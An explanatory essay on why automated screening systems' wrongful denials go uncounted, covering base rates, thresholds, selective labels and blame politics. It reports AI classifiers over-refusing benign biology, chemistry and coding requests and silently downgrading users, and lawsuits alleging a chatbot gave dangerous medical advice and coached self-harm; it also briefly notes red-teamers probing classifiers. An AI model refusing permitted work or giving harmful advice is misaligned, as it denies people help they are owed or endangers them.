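# Why wrongful denials by AI gatekeepers go unseen, and how to count them

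## Screening systems, thresholds and two kinds of error

A screening system automatically lets through or holds back requests, payments, posts or claims. Some use machine-learning models trained on past cases, while others only compare databases and pick out the records that disagree. Web shops, social networks, tax offices and AI companies all use them, mostly because they have too many cases for people to review individually. Every screening system makes two kinds of error. It can let a harmful or ineligible case through, which engineers call a miss or a false negative. It can also hold back a legitimate case, which engineers call a false positive and the person affected would more likely call a wrongful denial.

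### Four kinds of system

Payment fraud screens determine whether a card purchase goes ahead. When a shopper orders boots from a web shop that takes payments through Stripe, a large payment processor, Stripe's Radar screen gives the purchase a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 75 or more counts as high risk, and Radar blocks high-risk payments by default. A shop owner who recognises the customer can add her to an allow list, but this does not retry the payment, so the sale is lost unless she tries again.

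Misuse classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests to a large AI model, and the model's answers, for dangerous content. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions because it feared that someone would use the model to develop a biological weapon. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, a step known as fallback. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic announced an update that cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, and said that questions about reading lab results would now get through more often. So before the August update, a patient who pasted in a blood test could easily end up with the weaker model.

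Content filters remove posts that break a platform's rules. In September 2026 Sam Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI, posted a TikTok video warning against a trend for sinister images of the Cat in the Hat outside homes and schools, some carrying threats. TikTok took the video down for violating its guidelines. In *Your Own Record Will Not Save You*, Illingworth (2026) reports having no way to find out whether a person ever watched it.

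Eligibility checks test whether someone still qualifies for a benefit or for insurance. In August 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, began large-scale comparisons of its child benefit records with airline data to find parents who had moved abroad. A parent who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, over the land border, could look like an emigrant. HMRC suspended payments at once and then wrote to ask for proof of residence, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. In the United States, the government halted health-insurance subsidies for about 189,000 people after checking records that listed them as dead or as having other government coverage, according to IBTimes UK's *RFK Jr Defends Cutting 189,000 Obamacare Subsidies* (2026).

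### Scores, thresholds and base rates

In most screens, a model gives each case a score, an estimate of how suspect it is, and the system acts on every case whose score reaches a threshold. Worldline, another payment company, gives its merchants a score that stands for the percentage chance of fraud, so that 10 means one chance in ten, and each merchant enters the score at which the system should decline. Stripe now offers to set the threshold for the shop, which picks a goal in *Radar risk settings*, from "Maximize protection" to "Maximize revenue". Either way somebody makes a choice, and the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

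A system without a score has a threshold too. The pilot of HMRC's check picked out claimants who, according to travel data, had been absent for more than 12 weeks. A limit of eight weeks would have caught more emigrants, but also more people on long visits to a sick relative.

How a threshold performs also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that really are harmful or ineligible. For most screens it is tiny. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, counts 17.06 million frauds among 111.05 billion card payments in 2024, or about one in 6,500. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, such as those made online, and 0.003% for payments in person. These figures leave out frauds that screens stopped, so the rate among attempted payments must be somewhat higher.

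### The same mistakes, measured two ways

Take a misuse classifier that handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each request then ends in one of four ways:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 (wrongful denials) | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

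This system wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests (9,990 out of 999,000), which is its false positive rate. Of the requests it blocks, 91% are harmless (9,990 out of 10,940), which is its wrong-denial share. Both rates have the same numerator, but the first is a fraction of all harmless requests and the second is a fraction of all blocked requests. Statisticians call the wrong-denial share the false discovery rate. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) explains it with an insurer that screens claims, where it is the error rate among the claims the insurer's model labels fraudulent.

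Operators can seldom fill in this table because they usually learn the true outcome only for cases they let through, a problem researchers call selective labels.

The two measures come apart because of the base rate. Write *w* for the base rate, *t* for the share of harmful cases caught and *f* for the false positive rate. The formula, in the form that *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) gives for medical tests, is then:

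wrong-denial share = (1 − *w*) × *f* / [*w* × *t* + (1 − *w*) × *f*]

If 100,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 1,000, the same classifier would catch 95,000 of them and block 9,000 harmless ones. The share of denials that were wrong would fall from 91% to under 9%.

People are bad at this calculation. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) uses a standard puzzle in which a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test wrongly comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. If the test never misses a sick person, someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill, because about 50 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky identified the tendency to ignore the base rate, and a known remedy is to work with counts of people instead of percentages, as in the table above.

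In computer security, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that software for detecting network intruders needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear idea how low. Ignoring the base rate can even reverse the ranking of two products. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates how programs that detect AI-generated images would perform if 1% of the images were synthetic. One detector would be right in 57% of its alerts, while an ensemble of detectors, with a false positive rate 9.4 times as high, would be right in only 13%.

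Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has published both kinds of figure for a live system. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten of the posts it removed was removed by mistake, which is a wrong-denial share. Fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts were removed by mistake, which is close to a false positive rate because nearly all posts are legitimate. Meta reports the first figure as "precision", the percentage of removals that were correct, or 100% minus the wrong-denial share. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

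Neither percentage gives the number of mistakes. People post hundreds of billions of items on the two platforms each quarter, so a rate just under one in 1,000 would mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. Meta gives only an upper limit, and the true figure may be well below it. Meta's *False Positive Volume* adds that when the company removes more content, the number of wrongful removals rises even if precision holds steady.

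### What moving the threshold does

For the same million requests, we assume that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width that overlap a little. Real scores are less tidy, but the pattern is general. The middle row shows the system from the table above.

| Setting | Harmful caught | Misses | Harmless blocked | Wrong-denial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 99% | 10 | 49,950 | 98% |
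| Original threshold | 95% | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Looser threshold | 81% | 190 | 999 | 55% |
| Better classifier | 97% | 30 | 999 | 51% |

Tightening the threshold prevents 40 misses but blocks another 39,960 harmless requests, or 999 for each miss prevented. Loosening it spares 8,991 harmless requests but lets 140 more harmful ones through, so about 64 harmless requests are spared for each extra miss. Moving a given classifier's threshold can't reduce both errors at once, and the number of harmless requests blocked to prevent one more miss rises steeply at the strict end.

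Operators sometimes knowingly accept wrongful denials. Anthropic says its biology classifier blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. When the company tightened its cybersecurity safeguards, its *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

A classifier that separates the two groups better can make fewer mistakes of both kinds, as the last row of the table shows for one more standard deviation between the curves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gain at Anthropic. An earlier system had refused 0.38% of real traffic. The new one flagged 0.05% when it ran on live traffic without blocking anything, and in over 1,700 hours of attempts, hired testers found ways past it less often than past any other system in the study. Some of the flagged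 requests may have been harmful, so the 0.05% is not quite a false positive rate, but it is an upper limit on the share of traffic the system would wrongly stop.

An average over all traffic can hide a group that fares much worse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the earlier system, reports that it wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from a general knowledge exam and 26% of those from an expert-level set. Larger classifiers generally did better on both sets at the same level of protection, which suggests that the errors came from the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. A professional chemist in early 2025 would have faced a far stricter system than the overall refusal rate implied.

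Better information can reduce a screening system's errors without a better model. In HMRC's pilot, staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. HMRC dropped this step for the full rollout, largely because it was using temporary staff who could not do it. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the cases investigated in the rollout proved ineligible, against 54% in the pilot, and that 59% were eligible or cleared by a later payroll check. Applied to the 23,794 enquiries, the 59% figure gives roughly 14,000 families whose payments stopped without good reason. HMRC attributes the difference between the pilot and the rollout to its decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. That could explain part of the gap, but eligible families had still had their payments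 stopped.

### The forms a denial takes

An outright refusal is the plainest form of denial, but the person may still not learn its cause. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's classifiers read files, search results and stored memory along with the user's message, so content the user never typed can trigger a block. An account ban is harder to overlook and harder to undo. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who lose a Facebook or Instagram account by mistake often have only another AI system to appeal to.

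Delay is easier to leave out of the statistics. HMRC had finished about 76% of the enquiries into eligible families by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December. The final tally counts those families as eligible. HMRC could not tell the auditors the average time it took to restart a payment.

A user who is downgraded without notice and gets a poor answer has little reason to suspect a classifier. Claude now notifies users when it falls back to another model and labels the answer with that model's name. But Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had at first restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models in a way users could not see. After criticism, the company made the restriction visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

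Investigation is the form of denial that is easiest to miss, because the claim may still succeed. The Guardian found in 2024 that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims a British government system had flagged as high risk over three years were legitimate. More than 200,000 people had wrongly faced an investigation.

One claim is that a screen's misses usually come to light, because a cardholder disputes a charge or a victim complains, whereas when it turns away somebody legitimate, often nobody learns of the mistake, including the operator and sometimes the person refused. If that is true, whoever sets the threshold hears mostly about misses and will tend to set it too strict. The child benefit affair counts against the simplest version of this claim, because newspapers and Parliament took up the families' cases within weeks.

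## Why a screening system's own records hide its wrongful denials

The operator of a screening system has a record of every decision and can use those records to count misses fairly well. But even careful records are almost useless for counting wrongful denials, because blocking a case prevents the operator from finding out how it would have ended.

### Two payments in the log

Suppose Anna orders from a web shop with her own card, but she is abroad and using a new laptop, so her payment gets a risk score of 80. A thief using a stolen card number at the same shop also gets 80.

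If the shop blocks only scores of 90 and above, both payments go through. Some weeks later the owner of the stolen card disputes the charge, and the shop marks the payment as fraud. Nobody disputes Anna's payment, so after a few months the shop can count it as good. The log now holds two payments with the same score and opposite outcomes, which is the information needed to judge the threshold.

If the shop blocks scores of 75 and above, it stops both payments. It logs each one with a time, an amount, a score of 80 and the status "blocked". Neither entry will ever change, because nobody can dispute a charge that never took place, and Anna's payment can't go through and turn out to be good.

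Suppose that the million cases in the earlier example were payments, with the same numbers of errors. The operator can fill in this much of the table:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | ? | 50 | ? |
| Legitimate | ? | 989,010 | ? |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The column of let-through payments contains some errors, because some cardholders never check their statements and others dispute purchases they really made. The problem is worse for a misuse classifier, since an AI company may never learn what a user did with an answer. But the "Blocked" column has no outcomes at all, so the operator can't calculate the false positive rate or the wrong-denial share. It also can't calculate the share of fraud it catches, although people often assume that a count of misses is enough for that.

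### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The economist Charles Manski worked out what such records can and cannot establish. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, starts from cases like a survey in which some people decline to give their income. Let *y* = 1 if a payment is fraudulent, let *x* stand for everything the operator recorded about it, and let *z* = 1 if the system let it through and 0 if it blocked it. Then the true fraud rate among payments with features *x* is

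P(*y*=1 | *x*) = P(*y*=1 | *x*, *z*=1) × P(*z*=1 | *x*) + P(*y*=1 | *x*, *z*=0) × P(*z*=0 | *x*)

The log supplies three of the four terms on the right. The fourth, P(*y*=1 | *x*, *z*=0), is the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent, and it could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 and then 1 gives the lowest and highest fraud rates that fit the records. These rates differ by P(*z*=0 | *x*), the share of payments blocked.

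In the example, the overall fraud rate is between 0.005% (if no blocked payment was fraudulent) and 1.099% (if all were). The false positive rate is between 0 and 1.09%, so an operator that blocks a small share of payments knows that it wrongly blocks at most a small share of legitimate ones. But the share of fraud caught could be anything from 0 to 99.5%, and the wrong-denial share anything from 0 to 100%.

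With a hundred million payments instead of one million, the operator would have more precise figures for the payments it let through, but these ranges would stay the same. Manski distinguishes statistical problems, which shrink as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. Solving an identification problem requires either an assumption about the missing cases or a new way of collecting data.

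The overall figures make things look better than they are for somebody like Anna. If the shop blocks every payment that scores 75 or more, it blocks all payments like hers, so the log is consistent with any fraud rate among them from 0 to 100%. One model might estimate that rate at 90% and another at 5%. If the two agree about the payments that went through, they fit the log equally well, and no test on the log can show which is closer to the truth.

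### Courts and hospitals

Researchers in other fields met the same gap earlier, and work on bail gave it the name "selective labels." As Lakkaraju and colleagues explained in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), a court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. A model trained on released defendants therefore estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D*=1), the risk among people a judge had already considered safe enough to release, while the court wants P(*Y* | *X*), the risk among all defendants. This notation comes from *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018).

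Judges also see things missing from the file, such as a defendant's behavior in court, so released and detained people with identical files may differ. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only ranges for data like these in the general case, much as Manski did. To get single figures, it assumes that cases with the same recorded features have the same average outcome whether or not the decision-maker let them through, and that every kind of case has some chance of getting through.

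An automated threshold uses only the recorded features, so the worry about hidden information that arises with judges mostly goes away. But cases above the threshold have no chance of getting through, so the other assumption, that every case has some chance, fails for exactly the people whose treatment is in question. Lakkaraju and colleagues used disagreement among judges, since a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a stricter one would hold. The closest substitute for an automated screen is its own history. If the shop once blocked only scores of 90 and above, its old records hold outcomes for payments that scored between 75 and 90, and these are still informative if shoppers and thieves have not changed much since.

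In medicine this problem is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the bias with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers (91%) and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people (58%). The correction assumes that within each group the people who had biopsies are typical of those who did not. Scaling up the biopsy results on that assumption gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan caught only 57% of cancers and cleared 91% of healthy people.

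Hospitals follow up the cases that a test flags, so they don't see the cancers it misses. A payment firm has the opposite problem, because it gets outcomes for the cases its screen clears and therefore doesn't see false alarms. The correction used for medical tests would work here in principle, but it needs at least some blocked cases with a known outcome. Without any, the formula divides zero by zero, and with only a few, its estimates are unstable. In Cronin and Vickers' example, a single biopsy result that reduces the count of missed cancers from two to one raises the estimated share of cancers caught from 77% to 87%.

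Doctors who study diagnostic tests often missed the gap. Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias that the researchers had not recognised, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*.

### Good results on the visible cases

A model that does well on cases with known outcomes can do badly on the others. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, using emergency patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients,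 which is worse than random guessing.

This happened because doctors also sent patients with normal-looking tracings for the test when other signs worried them. Among tested patients, a normal tracing therefore often accompanied disease, and the models learned that pattern. The researchers had to use different outcomes for the two groups (stents and bypass operations for the tested, serious heart events within 30 days for the untested), which could explain part of the drop. This difference probably doesn't explain all of it, because models trained only on types of heart attack that do show up on a tracing still scored 0.680 to 0.709.

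A purely automated screen would not produce this pattern, because nobody adds outside information. But many operators have staff who release some flagged payments after a phone call, and those released payments are a poor guide to the rest.

Comparisons between groups can break down more completely. Imagine a lender that accepts 90% of the creditworthy men who apply and 50% of the creditworthy women. If it checks for unfairness using only applicants whose repayment it observed, it includes only people it accepted, so the acceptance rate is 100% for both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap measured this way is always zero, no matter whom the lender turns away.

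### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have studied what a learner can do about missing feedback. In the standard model of learning from a stream of cases, the learner accepts or rejects each case and then receives the right answer. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, changed the model so that the learner receives the answer only if it accepts, just as you find out whether an apple is bad only by biting it.

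In a small example, a stall has 10,000 apples, 100 of each of 100 varieties, and at most one variety is good. A learner that is always told whether the apple was good can reject everything until it has turned down one good apple, then accept that variety, so it makes at most one mistake. Under the apple-tasting rule, a learner finds out only about the apples it accepts, so one that rejects everything may turn down 100 good apples without ever learning it was wrong. To rule that out, it has to taste one apple of every variety, which means eating 100 bad ones if none is good. No fixed plan can therefore guarantee fewer than 100 mistakes.

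That 100 is the square root of 10,000, and for a large class of problems the unavoidable number of mistakes grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows that this remains true, up to a logarithmic factor, even when the learner can choose which case to look at next, although some easier problems can then be learned with far fewer mistakes. Almost all methods relied on random choices until *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) introduced a widely applicable one that does not, though its limit on mistakes is somewhat higher.

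All of these methods need tasting, which means letting some suspect cases through. If a screen blocks every suspect case, its operator cannot find out which ones were legitimate, so some operators let a small random share of flagged cases proceed. The theory is less help in deciding how many, because it counts accepting a bad case and rejecting a good one as one mistake each, and a fraud team would rarely weigh them equally.

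### How retraining can make a system stricter

Operators retrain their models on recent records to keep up with new kinds of fraud, and they must decide how to treat the blocked cases. Lenders have long faced this choice. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes the two usual approaches, which are "known good-bad" training, which uses only accepted applicants, and "reject inference", which fills in a guessed outcome for the refused ones.

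Retraining a model only on accepted applicants can entrench a mistake. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo construct a case in which every applicant would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which runs from 0 to a fixed maximum. It scores one type of applicant, 10% of the total, at +θ and the other type at −θ. Everyone with a score of at least 0 gets a loan, so any model with θ above 0 refuses 90% of applicants. The lender then retrains on the accepted 10%, all of whom repaid, and the best fit to those data is the largest θ allowed. If the maximum is 5, the new model gives the refused applicants less than a 1% chance of repaying. If the lender had outcomes for everyone, retraining would set θ to 0 and all applicants would be accepted.

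The example is deliberately crude, since a slightly more flexible model could have learned that both types repay, but it proves that the error has no built-in limit. The same paper offers a partial remedy. The lender states a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying and trains its model against the worst case within those ranges. The possible error then depends on how many applicants the lender refuses and how wide the ranges are. In a simulated lending market, this method performed almost as well as training with every outcome known. Without outside knowledge, though, the lender has to use a range of 0 to 100%.

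Leaving blocked cases out of the training data can also make a model too lenient. A fraud model trained only on payments that went through has no examples of the blatant frauds its predecessor stopped, so it may approve them. That gives operators a legitimate reason to record blocked cases as fraud. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a careful version of this for human decisions, which treats experts' rejections as the true outcome for kinds of cases they almost always reject. They tested it on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports to investigate. It changed overall accuracy very little on the real data, but helped a lot on partly artificial data constructed so that the workers' confident rejections were correct. The method therefore depends on the experts being right, and the researchers warn that experts may agree because they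 share a misconception. An automated threshold always gives the same verdict on the same case, so its consistency is not evidence that it is right.

In the example of a million payments, recording every block as fraud would give the next model 10,990 "frauds", of which 9,990 are legitimate payments. The total includes the 50 frauds the system missed, which are labeled correctly, while the wrongful denials are recorded as frauds it stopped. Both push the next model to be suspicious of people like Anna, and the 989,010 good payments that were approved protect only shoppers who resemble the ones who got through. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes the reverse error in medicine, where data sets often record untested patients as healthy. If doctors test women less often for heart disease, a model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for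 women, which increases the bias.

The system does not necessarily become stricter every time. An operator that blocks the riskiest 1% of payments will keep the total steady, though it may still block the wrong people. If the system does become stricter, its records will make the change look like progress. Under the stricter threshold in the earlier example, it blocks 50,940 payments and misses 10 frauds. Anyone who treats every block as a caught fraud will conclude that it now catches 99.98% of fraud, up from 99.5%. In fact it catches 99%, up from 95%, and the false positive rate has risen from 1% to 5%.

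### Totals of "fraud prevented"

The same bookkeeping lies behind a figure that companies and agencies like to publish, the amount of fraud their systems have prevented. If each payment in the example is worth $100 and the operator counts every blocked payment as prevented fraud, the totals come out like this:

| Setting | Payments blocked | Reported as prevented | Fraud really stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
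| Looser threshold | 1,809 | $180,900 | $81,000 |
| Original threshold | 10,940 | $1,094,000 | $95,000 |
| Stricter threshold | 50,940 | $5,094,000 | $99,000 |

Compared with the original threshold, the stricter one stops another $4,000 of fraud and adds $4 million to the reported total, almost all of it legitimate customers' money.

In October 2024 the US Treasury announced that it had prevented and recovered over $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments in the fiscal year, up from $652.7 million the year before (Government Executive, 2024). About $1 billion of this was recovered with the help of machine learning that detects cheque fraud. Those payments had gone out and then proved bad, so their outcome was known. The other $3 billion or so was in prevented payments. According to PYMNTS's *US Treasury*, $500 million came from expanded risk-based screening and $2.5 billion from identifying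 and prioritising high-risk transactions.

This breakdown sorts the money by method but doesn't show what made a stopped payment count as improper. If staff confirmed each case, for instance by finding that the payee had died, the $3 billion could be entirely accurate. But if the total includes every payment that the system flagged and nobody later released, it would include payments owed to every legitimate payee who gave up trying to collect.

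The amount prevented rose about nineteenfold in a year, from $154.9 million in 2023, but this growth does not by itself show that the screening improved. The Treasury was extending its tools to more agencies and programmes at the time, and wider coverage alone would raise the total. The total also depends on who is counting. An award citation from Service to America Medals credits the same effort with $7 billion for 2024, against the same $652 million for the year before.

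The British child benefit check illustrates how far the two definitions can differ. If HMRC had totalled its savings on the day it suspended the payments, it could have counted every suspended payment, including those of the roughly 14,000 families cut off without good reason.

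## Who hears about each kind of error

An operator can't count its wrongful denials from its own records, so reports of them have to come from outside, usually from the people refused. The victim has to know that something went wrong and be able to prove it, and it helps if the event has a date and somebody to blame. After that, it matters who can sue and whether any legislator takes an interest.

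### One question, two errors

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together. The chatbot wrongly says it is safe, and he ends up in hospital. He knows he is ill, the hospital has a record of when he was admitted, and the transcript contains the chatbot's exact advice.

A woman asks about taking two medicines together, and a misuse classifier blocks the question because it mentions a lethal dose. The answer would have warned her that they interact. Without it, she takes both and ends up in hospital. Her doctors record a drug interaction, but nobody records that a chatbot declined to answer her a week earlier, and she may not connect the two herself. If she does and sues, she has to show that the answer would have been right, that she would have followed it, and that the company owed her an answer.

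Lawsuits over cases like the man's have become familiar. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of eight US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegation that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which let a state act for the public without requiring any victim to go to court.

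*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints filed against the company in two days, eight by states and five by private plaintiffs. The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, and the complaints draw on warnings from whistleblowers inside the company. The alleged harms also include bad tax advice and the collection of children's data, but none of the harms listed comes from a refusal to answer a question.

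Florida had sued in June, accusing OpenAI of hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). California followed in November (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). That makes at least ten state lawsuits in six months. Their claims are still allegations, but a company has to answer them in court. Refusals can cause trouble too, as Anthropic learned from complaints about Claude Fable 5, but customer complaints are much easier for a company to handle than a state lawsuit.

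### The drug nobody could name

People have had this argument about drug regulation for over fifty years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before a company can sell it, so it can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a good one.

The FDA's modern rules grew out of an error that the agency mostly avoided, letting a harmful drug onto the market. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had blocked its sale in the United States because she thought the testing inadequate. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) reports that about 20,000 Americans still received it as an experimental drug and that ten babies were born with deformities. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove drugs effective as well as safe and put drug testing under FDA supervision.

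The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effect of the 1962 drug law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted how many new drugs companies would introduce from the size of the market. For the years after 1962 it predicted about 41 a year, but the actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16.1, down from 41.5 before the law. He estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, much more than they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

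In 1973 Peltzman defended this work before a Senate subcommittee whose chairman, Gaylord Nelson, challenged him to "name one, just one significant drug entity" that Americans were missing. Peltzman declined. He was an economist, not a pharmacologist, and much of the loss he had estimated came from drugs that nobody had developed. Nelson replied that his study was "totally useless". The FDA made better objections, saying that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the flow of really important drugs had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman's model accounted for the earlier decline, and he later answered that the agency's idea of an important drug was subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant drop.

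William Wardell, a pharmacologist, got further because he could name the missing drugs. He compared the medicines sold in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, then asked doctors in both countries about the ones that only Britain had. British doctors considered them important. Most American doctors had not heard of them, so neither they nor their patients had reason to miss them. The worst gap was in heart medicine, where the FDA approved no new drugs between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official, who distrusted the drug companies, had been able to hold up new heart drugs. In 1974 the head of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs took back the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing.

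Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, blamed Congress for the agency's caution. He said there had been so many hearings criticising the approval of a drug that the FDA had not tried to count them, but it could not find one in its whole history about a failure to approve a drug. He had an interest in saying so, because he had been harshly criticised at several of those hearings. In an oral history held by the FDA, he recalled that the hearings also caused some delay, because they tied up senior staff for weeks when they could have been approving new drugs. He also recalled that some critics accused him of approving drugs too slowly, while others accused him of approving bad ones.

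Schmidt's claim about hearings soon went out of date. In 1980 GAO, Congress's auditor, told a House subcommittee in *FDA Drug Approval* that the approval process delayed important medicines. Later that decade, people with AIDS, who knew which experimental drugs they wanted and how long they had to live, protested against the FDA. A speaker quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* credits them with making the agency see that it had been "protecting people to death". Several scholars agree.

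In February 2026 a Senate committee held the kind of hearing that Schmidt could not find. *FDA's handling of rare disease therapies criticized in Senate hearing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports testimony that the FDA had turned down at least 23 treatments for rare diseases since the start of 2025. The witnesses included the mother of a child with a form of childhood dementia and a neurologist who had written the agency six letters about a drug for ataxia, a loss of coordination, and received no reply. In July a member of Congress complained in a statement that the agency had demanded a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It is not clear that any of these refusals was a mistake. The FDA wanted a placebo-controlled trial of the ataxia drug, which the neurologist considered unethical. Without one, the two sides will probably keep disagreeing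 about whether the drug works.

So some of a regulator's wrongful denials are more likely to come to light than others. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed a drug faster when the disease got more media coverage and when the richest patient group for it had more money. Which party controlled Congress or the White House made no visible difference. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter also observed that investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to weigh in when a review deadline comes up. People can criticise a missed deadline more easily than a vague delay. Carpenter wasn't pleased with the result, and wanted legislators to care more about the quality of reviews than their speed.

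### Blame, and the case of Baby P

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver described this behaviour in general terms in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians work harder to escape blame than to earn credit. He listed ways they do this, including passing the buck, finding a scapegoat and giving up their own discretion so that nobody can hold them responsible for the outcome. An automated threshold can serve that last purpose rather well, since officials can attribute the decision to the formula.

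If Weaver is right, officials will avoid whichever error people are likely to blame them for, so they may not always be too strict. In child protection, the error they are likely to be blamed for is leaving a child with dangerous parents.

Peter Connelly, whom the newspapers called Baby P, died in north London in August 2007 at the age of 17 months, after months of abuse. Social workers, doctors and police had seen him dozens of times. After a court convicted his mother, her boyfriend and the boyfriend's brother in November 2008, The Sun collected more than a million signatures calling for the social workers to be sacked, and a government minister removed the head of the local children's services on live television. Social workers across England then asked courts to let them take many more children into care. Cafcass, the agency that represents children in these cases, received 6,488 applications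 in the year to March 2009 and 8,832 in the next, a rise of 36%. By 2016–17 the number was about 14,600.

Part of the first jump was a rebound. In May 2008 the government had raised the court fee for a care case from £150 to several thousand pounds, and applications had dropped. The long rise after that must have had other causes besides publicity, because the publicity faded. The earlier threshold may also have been too lax. Cafcass asked the guardians it appoints for the children about a sample of the new cases, and they mostly thought the applications were justified, and some overdue. But nobody can look up how many of the children would have been fine at home. A child's death leads to an inquest and sometimes a trial, but when a child is taken from a family that would have coped, the removal is recorded in her file as protection.

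### When the person refused makes the noise

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), by the economist Canice Prendergast, describes the opposite pattern. In its model, an official decides whether to give customers something they want, such as a benefit or a visa. The official's superiors can't check every case, so they rely on complaints. Customers complain when they are wrongly refused but keep quiet when they are wrongly approved, because they got what they wanted. An official who wants to avoid complaints will therefore approve too many people, and the wrongful approvals will stay hidden.

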